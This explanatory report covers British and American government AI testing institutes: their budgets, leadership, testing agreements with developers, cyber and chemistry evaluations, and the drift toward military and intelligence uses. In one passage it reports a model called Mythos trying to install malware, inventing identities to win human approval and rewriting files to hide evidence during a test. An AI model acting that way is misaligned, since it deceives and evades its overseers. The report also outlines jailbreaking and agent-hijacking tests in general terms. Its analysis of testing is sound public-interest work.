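# Government AI Safety Institutes: Civilian Mission and Security Work

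## What are government AI safety institutes, and what do they test?

An AI safety institute is a government-funded body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies. Both original institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. In autumn 2026, the American one became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official web page. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian measurement agency.

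Governments created these institutes because a handful of companies were building models whose abilities outsiders could hardly check, and many governments lacked the technical staff to try. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, gave his reason to the New York Times: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The Indian Express carried the feature as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Critics at the time thought the institute might slow innovation or repeat work that the companies already did, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

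### Testing by agreement

Neither the British nor the American institute licenses or bans models, so a developer that dislikes their findings may release its model anyway. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the American institute, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. The article's example is the Commerce Department's decision in 2026 to put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline, and CAISI's lead reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the decision came out of a contest among people the president listens to, and the evaluations apparently had little influence on it.

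The institutes rely on a bargain with developers rather than on legal power. NIST (2026) set out the American terms in a March presentation. The developer gives privileged access to its models before and after release, and waives its terms of service so that government staff may try to break the safeguards. In return, it gets the results in confidence and can use them to improve those safeguards. The British arrangement is much the same. The testers report a weakness, and the company tries to fix it and tells them what it did. Both arrangements depend on the developers' continuing consent, and a company that came to distrust the purpose of the testing could stop supplying models.

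An agreement of this sort can still have an effect. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. They list none from CAISI, its US counterpart, although CAISI's technical staff have a strong reputation in Washington.

### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards work. For example, CAISI's staff built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to measure how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) working inside it.

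Pre-deployment access means a developer lets testers use a model before its public release. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it announced in April 2026 but held back from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

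Some evaluations test a model's safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched four of the British institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of questions and prompts until it returned a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Results like these show that a determined user can get past a chatbot's refusals, but not whether the recipe would work or whether the hacking tips would help anyone who didn't already know them.

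A reduced-safeguard model is a version that testers receive with its refusals or filters weakened or removed, which makes it easier to measure how much the model knows. Testers can, for example, ask it a hundred virology questions and grade every answer. According to Eastern Eye, the British researchers work with models that have many of the public version's restrictions removed.

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. For example, testers might let a model write and run its own code on a hacking puzzle, with several attempts, before recording a failure. Without that effort, a low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly.

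The American and British institutes test for some of the same things. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also has CAISI assess foreign systems, look for backdoors in them, and report on the state of international competition. The British institute's list includes cyber misuse and safeguards, but much of it concerns how the models themselves behave. It covers whether a system does what its makers intend, how people could keep control of one that doesn't, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to stop it. Tests of cyber ability can also reveal such behaviour unexpectedly. Eastern Eye reports that in one exercise, Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific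 instructions to do so. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

### The two institutes today

The table is current as of late 2026, except for the British institute's staffing and leadership, which come from its own page as of June.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Present name | CAISSI | AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| Earlier names | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | AI Safety Institute |
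| Host | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Regular yearly funding | $10 million | £66 million (a little under $90 million) |
| Staff | About 30, by inference | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Head | Arvind Raman, acting | Adam Beaumont, interim |

Both institutes have temporary heads. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* that Raman, who was already running NIST, then took over. Beaumont was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He works with the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, whose background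 is in technology investing.

The figure of about 30 staff at CAISI is a rough estimate derived from two reports. Transformer puts the British staff at more than three times the American, and the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in Britain. If the British total is well above 100 counting policy and operations staff, the American number could be somewhat higher.

Published comparisons of the budgets also disagree, because they use different figures for the American body. The Associated Press, in a November story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. In July, Transformer put it at about $15 million for the year and the British institute's at almost six times as much. The British institute's own page gives £66 million, or about $89 million at the exchange rate that Hürriyet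 Daily News used in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October. That is 5.9 times Transformer's American figure and 8.9 times the Associated Press's, so the Associated Press would have been closer with one-ninth.

The two American figures differ because Transformer counts a loan. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes in *FY26 Appropriations*, sets aside "up to $10,000,000" for the center. The amount was the same in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer adds $5 million, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. The loan is probably the $10 million that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced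 for the institute in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*. Both figures are defensible, since $10 million is the regular budget and about $15 million is what the institute had to spend in 2026 with the loan.

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 supports the lower figure as the baseline. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing document for a hearing, reports that the administration asked for an extra $16.053 million for CAISI, for a total of $27 million, which implies a baseline of just under $11 million. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, which could roughly double the center's staff if most of them went there. A House bill to give the center a basis in law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has said the real need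 is closer to $100 million.

Some British figures in the press are much larger than £66 million and shouldn't be compared with a single year of American funding. Mint's *AI oversight* says the institute got £240 million in 2025 but puts its annual budget at about £66 million, so the larger sum presumably covers several years. The New York Times reports £360 million in total government backing. The October 2026 budget then added £120 million, as TechRadar reported in *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The gap between the two institutes could widen considerably, depending on how many years that money has to last.

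### Three kinds of security work

Officials use the word "security" for several quite different activities, often in the same statement. Announcing the institute's new name in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, listed its subjects as serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also named its partners, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and "the national security community". An institute can test models for bioweapons knowledge without working for the military, because the subject of a test doesn't determine who it is for.

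The institutes were originally set up to study security risks to the public, and the anthrax exercise is an example of that work. Although the exercise concerns a weapon, the result goes to the developer, who can repair the safeguard, which benefits the public.

Institutes advise security agencies by passing on what they have learned so that the agencies can prepare. The British institute does this with the country's national security agencies. The American institute chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. One of the taskforce's goals, in NIST's words, is to distribute findings to national security partners "for use in their mission space". Under such an arrangement, an institute can choose what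 to study and still have little say in how its findings are used. NIST's phrase does not limit them to defensive uses, and an intelligence service's missions are not all defensive.

Doing tasks for security agencies is a further step, because the agency then sets the question that the institute's staff work to answer. In a civilian example of this kind of service, CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate AI models for federal use. GSA described the help as tools, advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks (standard test sets), and support for hands-on testing in real federal workflows. Few people would worry about a purchasing office getting this help, but for an armed force the same service could mean finding the best model for a military job.

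Real assignments don't always fit neatly under one of these descriptions. NIST has CAISI coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence community to develop evaluation methods and to "conduct evaluations and assessments", which could mean either joint safety tests or commissioned work. A 2026 NIST job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, describes a role that involves evaluating American and foreign systems, tracking threats to national security and producing briefings. Someone in that role might study how well a Chinese model can hack. The same test set could be used for a public warning, for advice to the National Security Agency, or to answer a question the agency had asked. Readers could tell which kind of work it was only if they knew who asked for the study, who received the results and what the recipients were free to do with them.

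The dispute over these institutes is mainly about their advice and tasks. Hardly anyone objects to a government testing whether a chatbot will help someone make anthrax. The worry is about what else a government might do with the evaluation capacity those tests require, meaning the people, test sets, software, computing power, model access and secure facilities.

Can a government redirect capacity it built for public safety to military or intelligence purposes? Does an institute's mission change what its researchers study and what they may publish? Should a civilian institute refuse when a security agency asks for help?

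## How can a safety evaluation be put to military or intelligence use?

An evaluation of a dangerous capability measures how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm. A government needs this measurement whether it wants to prevent the harm or to learn how useful the model would be to its own hackers, and the testers needn't change anything for the second purpose. Testing produces a description of the threat, a test set, a working setup for the model, scores and a report, any of which another office could use. It is less clear how much security agencies (armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence services) would gain from them, because these agencies have money and experts of their own.

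### From choosing a threat to writing a report

One British test, "The Last Ones," is public in enough detail to follow from start to finish. It is a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the UK institute built it because hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together.

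Testers start by choosing a threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what they have to identify: the harmful outcome, who would cause it, what tools that person already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and what changes as a result, such as the speed of an attack or the expertise it takes. In "The Last Ones", the harm is the theft of sensitive data from a protected database. The bottleneck is skilled labour, since the institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

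This stage produces a written account of what limits attackers. A defence ministry could use it to decide which of its networks to protect first. An offensive cyber unit could use it to choose tasks for a model, although a competent unit probably knows its own bottlenecks already. The choice of threat also determines how the institute's staff will spend their time, so an agency that chooses the threat benefits from directing their work even before there are any results.

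*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of 32 steps in nine milestones, in which the attacker explores a practice network, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the database. Testers can reuse the network with every new model, and a military unit could use it to compare models or to rehearse. Other researchers build such networks too, so this one is replaceable. A long run of comparable scores takes more time to build, but the institute publishes much of it.

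The testers then need a model, preferably one with reduced safeguards. Developers in the United States "frequently" supply such models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The model may be the most useful thing in the process for another office, because it is a working tool and everything else is only information about one.

Elicitation produces a method that sets which tools the model gets, how it plans, and how long it may keep trying. In "The Last Ones", the models ran inside a standard agent program with common security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Mythos was still improving at that limit, and the institute expects a larger budget would have raised its score further. An offensive unit could copy the method immediately, but this one was so ordinary that the unit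 would mostly learn how much computing to pay for.

The institute scores each attempt on whether the model finishes and how many steps it completes. Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April 2026, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Partial scores show where a model gets stuck. On a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, the April version of Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its skill with the industrial equipment. A defender could use a result like that as an indication of which barriers still hold, and an attacker could use it to decide where to put a human expert.

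The last product is the report. In its public summary, the institute advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre for more help. The centre is part of GCHQ, so the institute's findings reach a branch of an intelligence service through routine defensive work. This use is documented and is the one most people would want.

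### What four readers would learn

In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions of Mythos could differ this much by chance about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real improvement, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never finished it.

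A model can now do two or three days of skilled work by itself once an attacker has a foothold in a network, which gives small companies a good reason to spend money on basic protection. But the evaluation doesn't test whether a company's alarms would go off, because the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alert.

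A regulator would care most that the model's results improved between April and May while its name stayed the same. If the rules required only a single test before release, the regulator could approve a weaker version than the one people later use. The scores also don't measure other things a regulator would need to know, such as how many people would misuse the model and how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one.

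A buyer, such as a ministry that wants a model to find holes in its own systems, also needs to know which version the testers used. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the public disagreement about Mythos arose partly because some people were citing tests of an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. The buyer would also want to know how often the model raises false alarms, which a simulated attack can't show. XBOW, a software security testing company, found that Mythos tends to overstate how much its discoveries matter in practice, according to results that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

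An offensive cyber unit would learn from the evaluation which model to ask for and roughly how much computing it needs. It could also estimate its chance of success over several attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give about an 83% chance of at least one success. But this holds only if nobody is monitoring the network, because a failed attempt may otherwise alert the owner and spoil the rest. Spies in particular need to stay unnoticed, and "The Last Ones" doesn't measure whether a model can avoid detection.

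The institute plans to fix the omission by building simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports similar experiments. One AI agent attacks a network, starting with little more than the address of an entry point, and the experiments include a second agent that defends it. Defenders will learn much more from tests of this kind than from the present ones. An offensive unit will also learn whether a model can beat a defended network, which is probably what it most wants to know. It is hard to see how a designer could make the test better for safety purposes without also making it more useful for attack.

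### Chemistry questions kept out of sight

A written test raises the problem in another form, because the questions themselves may be worth keeping secret. DualChem, published in October 2026, has 600 questions. The American company Scale AI built it with the US institute under a February 2025 joint research agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and each could plausibly come from an honest chemist or from someone with worse intentions. Scale had asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

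Scale ran roughly 30 models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Madhu Sehwag, the company's research lead, was more surprised that models often recognised that a question was dual-use (open to both good and harmful purposes) and answered it anyway. She had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a separate chemistry test, found similar inconsistency, with many models either refusing harmless requests or answering questions about controlled substances.

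Sehwag said her team wanted to study how much a novice gains from a model. But the 67% comes from written questions, so it measures the model's answers and doesn't show that a novice could carry them out in a laboratory.

Scale keeps the questions private, which testers call holding them out. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, explained that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores unreliable. Secrecy also allows more realistic questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the public chemistry test WMDP-Chem has 408 multiple-choice questions and leaves out whatever its makers considered too sensitive to release. Models in that report scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on it. Guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right, so those scores don't mean that WMDP-Chem is easier than DualChem.

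The government benefits most clearly from the secrecy, because it gets scores it can trust more. Scale, which sells testing to companies as well as governments, also benefits. Fenkell said it could build such tests "over and over again across any domains they care about". Demand for them may be steady, because test questions become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many items in existing biology tests no longer show anything about what new models can do.

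If DualChem's questions leaked along with their model answers, they would give a novice an expert-written guide to the borderline areas of chemistry. A state weapons programme has its own chemists and would learn less from them. It might be more interested in the results for the 30 models, which would show which one knows the most and refuses the least. Outsiders also can't check a score on questions they can't see, so whoever holds the questions could publish the flattering results and withhold the others. There is no sign that anyone has misused DualChem in any of these ways.

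*Mind the Chemical Gap*, by the newsletter writer osint4cbrne, suggests an open test built on events that are already public, so nothing in it would need to be secret. The model would see fragments of evidence, such as an oddity in customs records or an image of a facility, and would have to spot the one that matters. The test would contain nothing to help a poisoner, but an intelligence service might find it more useful than DualChem because intelligence analysts sift the same kinds of evidence.

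### Do security agencies need the help?

A security agency could benefit from an institute's results, tools, test sets, staff, access to models, and reputation. But the agencies employ their own specialists and can work in secret, so a small civilian body may have little to offer them in any of these areas.

Some evidence supports the doubt. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on a large scale. The agencies may have relied on the companies for part of their evidence, but they could evidently investigate without the institute taking the lead. Other federal agencies have also contributed expertise to the US institute, helping it build some of the private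 tests in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

There is also evidence against this doubt. The Washington Post, in a report quoted by thezvi, described a White House proposal for a large centre under the director of national intelligence that would evaluate new models. Officials would be unlikely to have suggested this if they thought the intelligence agencies already had all the evaluation capacity they needed. But such a centre could also leave the agencies with no need for a civilian institute. The doubt has to be tested separately for each thing an institute could provide, by asking whether an agency could get it elsewhere at a similar price.

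### Results: the DeepSeek evaluations

Reuse of results is the best documented of the five routes. In September 2025 the US institute, then called CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. Some of the findings would interest anyone who builds software with these models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When the testers used a common trick to get around refusals, that model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

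The same evaluation also served President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required the institute to study Chinese models and the state of international competition. The announcement covered price, the growth in downloads and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the exercise an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the word "adversary". A company choosing a model could still use the hijacking result, but it was presented as part of an argument for buying American.

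A second evaluation of DeepSeek, in May 2026, was plainer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the company's new model about eight months behind the American leaders. The institute used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability, δ*ⱼ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. On the scale the institute published, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds.

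DeepSeek's own figures had put the model level with American models only about two months old. Tests that the company left out of its comparison explain much of the gap between its estimate and the institute's. One was a programming test that the institute had kept private, on which DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Their scores were closer on a widely used public programming test, at 74% and 79%. The two tests cover different kinds of programming, so familiarity with the public one may explain only part of the difference.

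The interest in competition doesn't seem to have dictated the findings. The institute fixed its set of tests before it saw the results. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a result that someone promoting American products would have preferred to leave out. The choice of whom to test was political, but that doesn't make the test itself dishonest.

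Security agencies could use these results in ways that the institute never mentions. If agents built on a model obey planted instructions unusually often, an intelligence service has a reason to look for foreign organisations that use it, just as a company has a reason to avoid it. Nothing public shows that any service has done so. The gain would be modest, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and an agency could run the same tests itself. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a later Chinese model, is more relevant to an offensive cyber unit because it includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Even so, published success rates would save such a unit some time but give it little information that it couldn't find itself.

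A safety evaluation's results may matter more to policy than to operations. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, and any course in between requires testing them. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Their chairmen want the models out of federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. That proposal cannot be confidently attributed to the institute, since the committees ran their own seven-month investigation.

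### Tools and test sets: help for a government buyer

Evaluation tools spread more easily than results, sometimes because their makers give them away. When the US institute tested DeepSeek V4, it ran some of the tasks with Inspect, a toolkit that Britain's AI Security Institute had built and published. In June 2026 the British institute announced that it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations. Any army can download such software without the institute's consent, even if the institute refuses to work for it.

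The General Services Administration (GSA) gets advice on how to use the tools under its March 2026 agreement with the US institute. The work centres on USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out AI models before their agencies decide what to buy. ExecutiveGov reports that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding and covers "mission-specific use cases" as well as security and reliability. The institute will help write guidelines for assessing a model before an agency uses it, and will develop tools for measuring how well it works afterwards.

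This is a mild, documented form of redirection, in which skills an institute built to find dangers now also help officials buy software. GSA says that its goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Speed and security can conflict, because a buyer in a hurry wants to know when the model is good enough, even if a tester looking for danger has reason to keep going until something breaks.

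The agreement concerns government purchasing and doesn't mention weapons, but the work could have a military use. GSA and the institute intend other agencies to adopt their guidelines and checklists, and a method for measuring whether a model does one job well can largely be applied to other jobs. At about the same time, GSA was circulating a draft contract clause that would let the government use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", which would include lawful military work. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* notes the resemblance to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had led to a governmentwide ban on the company. FedScoop asked GSA whether it would publish its assessments and got no answer.

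This kind of help would benefit a defence ministry, mainly because the ministry wouldn't have to invent a sound method. It could instead hire a contractor such as Scale, which builds tests for governments and would presumably want the work. But a contractor couldn't immediately replace the held-out test sets, because their value depends on few people having seen them and new ones would take time to write.

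### Staff, model access and standing

People who can bring out a model's full ability are scarcer than the software they use. An agency could borrow them for a project, ask them to train its own staff or hire them. The documented movement of people, however, is mostly into the institutes. Evaluators from elsewhere in the American government may take part in the US institute's tests, and the interim head of the British institute came from GCHQ. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US institute has lost people recently but doesn't suggest that they left for security agencies.

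Lending staff to a large agency would hurt a small institute more than it would help the agency. If three people out of 30 spent six months on a defence project, the institute would lose a tenth of its staff for that time, and the public might never learn which studies it had put off. The agency would welcome three good evaluators, but its work would hardly depend on them. The exception would be when only the institute's staff had used a new kind of model, because for a few weeks nobody else in government would have comparable experience.

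Access to models looks like the strongest reason for an agency to need a civilian institute. An agency can write its own tests, but it can't test an unreleased model that the developer hasn't given it. However, the Pentagon has agreements with some AI companies that allow "all lawful purposes", so it doesn't need to go through a civilian institute for those companies' models. The institute could still provide earlier access, a version without safeguards, or a model from a company without such an agreement.

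Anthropic's case shows why the last of these matters. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that the company would not be added to the list. thezvi writes that the department was using Anthropic's models anyway, including Mythos, but gives no source. If a developer refuses military work but lets a civilian institute test its models to protect the public, a defence evaluator who joined the test would see what the developer had chosen not to sell. This is possible under the American agreements of May 2026, which allow evaluators from across government to take part and provide for testing in classified settings. No case is known in which a developer objected. Taking part in a test is also very different from using the model in an operation, though how different depends on the terms of access.

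A civilian institute has a reputation for neutrality that a security agency can't build for itself. The same score sounds more disinterested coming from a civilian measurement body than from an intelligence service. Lutnick's statement about DeepSeek drew on that reputation, so this use is documented, at least for trade and political rivalry. A security agency could use the reputation less visibly by having the institute ask a company for information that the company would hesitate to give to an intelligence service. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

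Heavy use could erode this standing and the trust that keeps developers supplying models. So far there is no sign of that. Jessica Tillipman, whom thezvi quotes, points out that none of the companies has withdrawn, even though the American terms include classified testing and models without safeguards. She doubts that a company with no interest in federal business would accept those terms. If she is right, developers may stay for the sake of government contracts long after they have stopped believing that the tests are only about safety.

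## How did the US institute move into security work, and what happened to its publications?

The American institute was doing security work before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Since then, officials outside the institute have gained more control over that work, and the public sees less of it. The Commerce Department rewrote the institute's remit in June 2025, and new agreements with developers in May 2026 allowed classified testing. In June 2026 an executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence service, the power to decide which models need special attention because of their hacking ability. That same month, White House officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models, and in November it still hadn't resumed.

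### Security work before 2025

Security was part of the institute's job from its first months, under the Biden administration, when "safety" was still in its name. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, the institute's head of AI safety. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) described his task as designing and running tests of the most advanced models that posed national security concerns.

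Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, dates the institute's move into security work even earlier. She attended the workshop in November 2023 at which NIST began to set up the institute, and asked that all the planned working groups deal with concerns such as bias and discrimination. NIST didn't take up the request, and a planned group called Society and Technology became Safety & Security. The name of one working group is weak evidence of a change of direction, but a much larger project a year later is further evidence of it.

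That project was TRAINS, the interagency taskforce on testing AI for national security, which the institute chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on 20 November 2024, two months before the change of president, as a way of carrying out a recent national security memorandum on AI. The taskforce had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, though NIST doesn't name the new members.

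The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, threats to critical infrastructure, and "conventional military capabilities". Testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent has an obvious public purpose, but the purpose of testing conventional military skill is more ambiguous. The government could learn what an enemy might do with the model, and the Defense Department would also learn how useful the model would be to its own forces. NIST didn't explain in the announcement which of these purposes it had in mind.

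Members lend the taskforce experts, technical infrastructure and other resources, and they develop tests and run risk assessments together. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, which have knowledge of nuclear weapons that a small measurement office couldn't build alone. In return, the agencies learn how the institute tests models. If they help write a test, they can presumably run it again without the institute.

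One founding member of the taskforce was the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as using the technology "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". If the office is still a member, its staff have reasons to read the taskforce's findings for military uses as well as warnings. The Trump administration inherited this channel between the institute and the armed forces.

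### The remit of June 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 after a year. She had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release. Trump had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that his plans for the institute were unclear.

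The US institute's duties became clearer on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He said the center would "evaluate and enhance US innovation" while keeping commercial AI secure by national security standards. Those duties can conflict. If staff found that an American model was unusually dangerous, publishing the result would help the public judge the model but might also help a foreign competitor.

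The Commerce Department's announcement, which Oduro quotes, also told the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The center was to become industry's main contact in the government and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The old institute had aimed to advance the science of AI safety with universities and civil society as well as companies. Oduro concedes that this work had been difficult even under Biden, and that bias and discrimination were often inadequately addressed.

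Much of the testing continued under the new name. The dangers named in the new remit were already on the TRAINS list, and the center was to work with most of the same departments. The remit put more emphasis on foreign systems, which led to the DeepSeek evaluations. The renaming therefore reflected a change in the reasons for testing, and in whose views were likely to influence the choice of work, more than a change in what was tested.

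The remit gave CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations, which staff can in principle publish, and left classified testing to other agencies. Some officials were already considering a larger role for those agencies. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. This was well before Anthropic announced Mythos, so alarm about that model can't fully explain what happened to the institute in 2026.

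In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. The institute changed its name for the second time that autumn, from CAISI to CAISSI, apparently only to match the new wording.

### Classified testing from May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for classified testing and for evaluators from across the government. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the president's AI Action Plan. The known partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic, so their terms have probably changed too.

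Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST says only that the agreements support such testing. How much of it has taken place isn't public.

Classified testing lets testers with security clearances use details of actual weapons or real attackers' methods, and find out whether a model supplies a missing step that no public test could mention. But the results may be as secret as the material used in the tests. An institute that does more of its work this way will publish less, even if nobody orders it to stop.

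Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the arrangement and called CAISI the right place in government for this work. But later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. By then the White House was preparing an order that would put other agencies in charge of much of the same work.

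### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Alarm over Mythos led to the order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he and his advisers had concerns and some executives objected. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. The order he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the rules on testing.

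Section 3 sets a 60-day deadline for the work and puts three cabinet members in charge: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the NSA), and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which defends civilian networks). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST), but they don't have to follow NIST's advice. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

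Clause (a) requires the leaders to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to make the assessments public.

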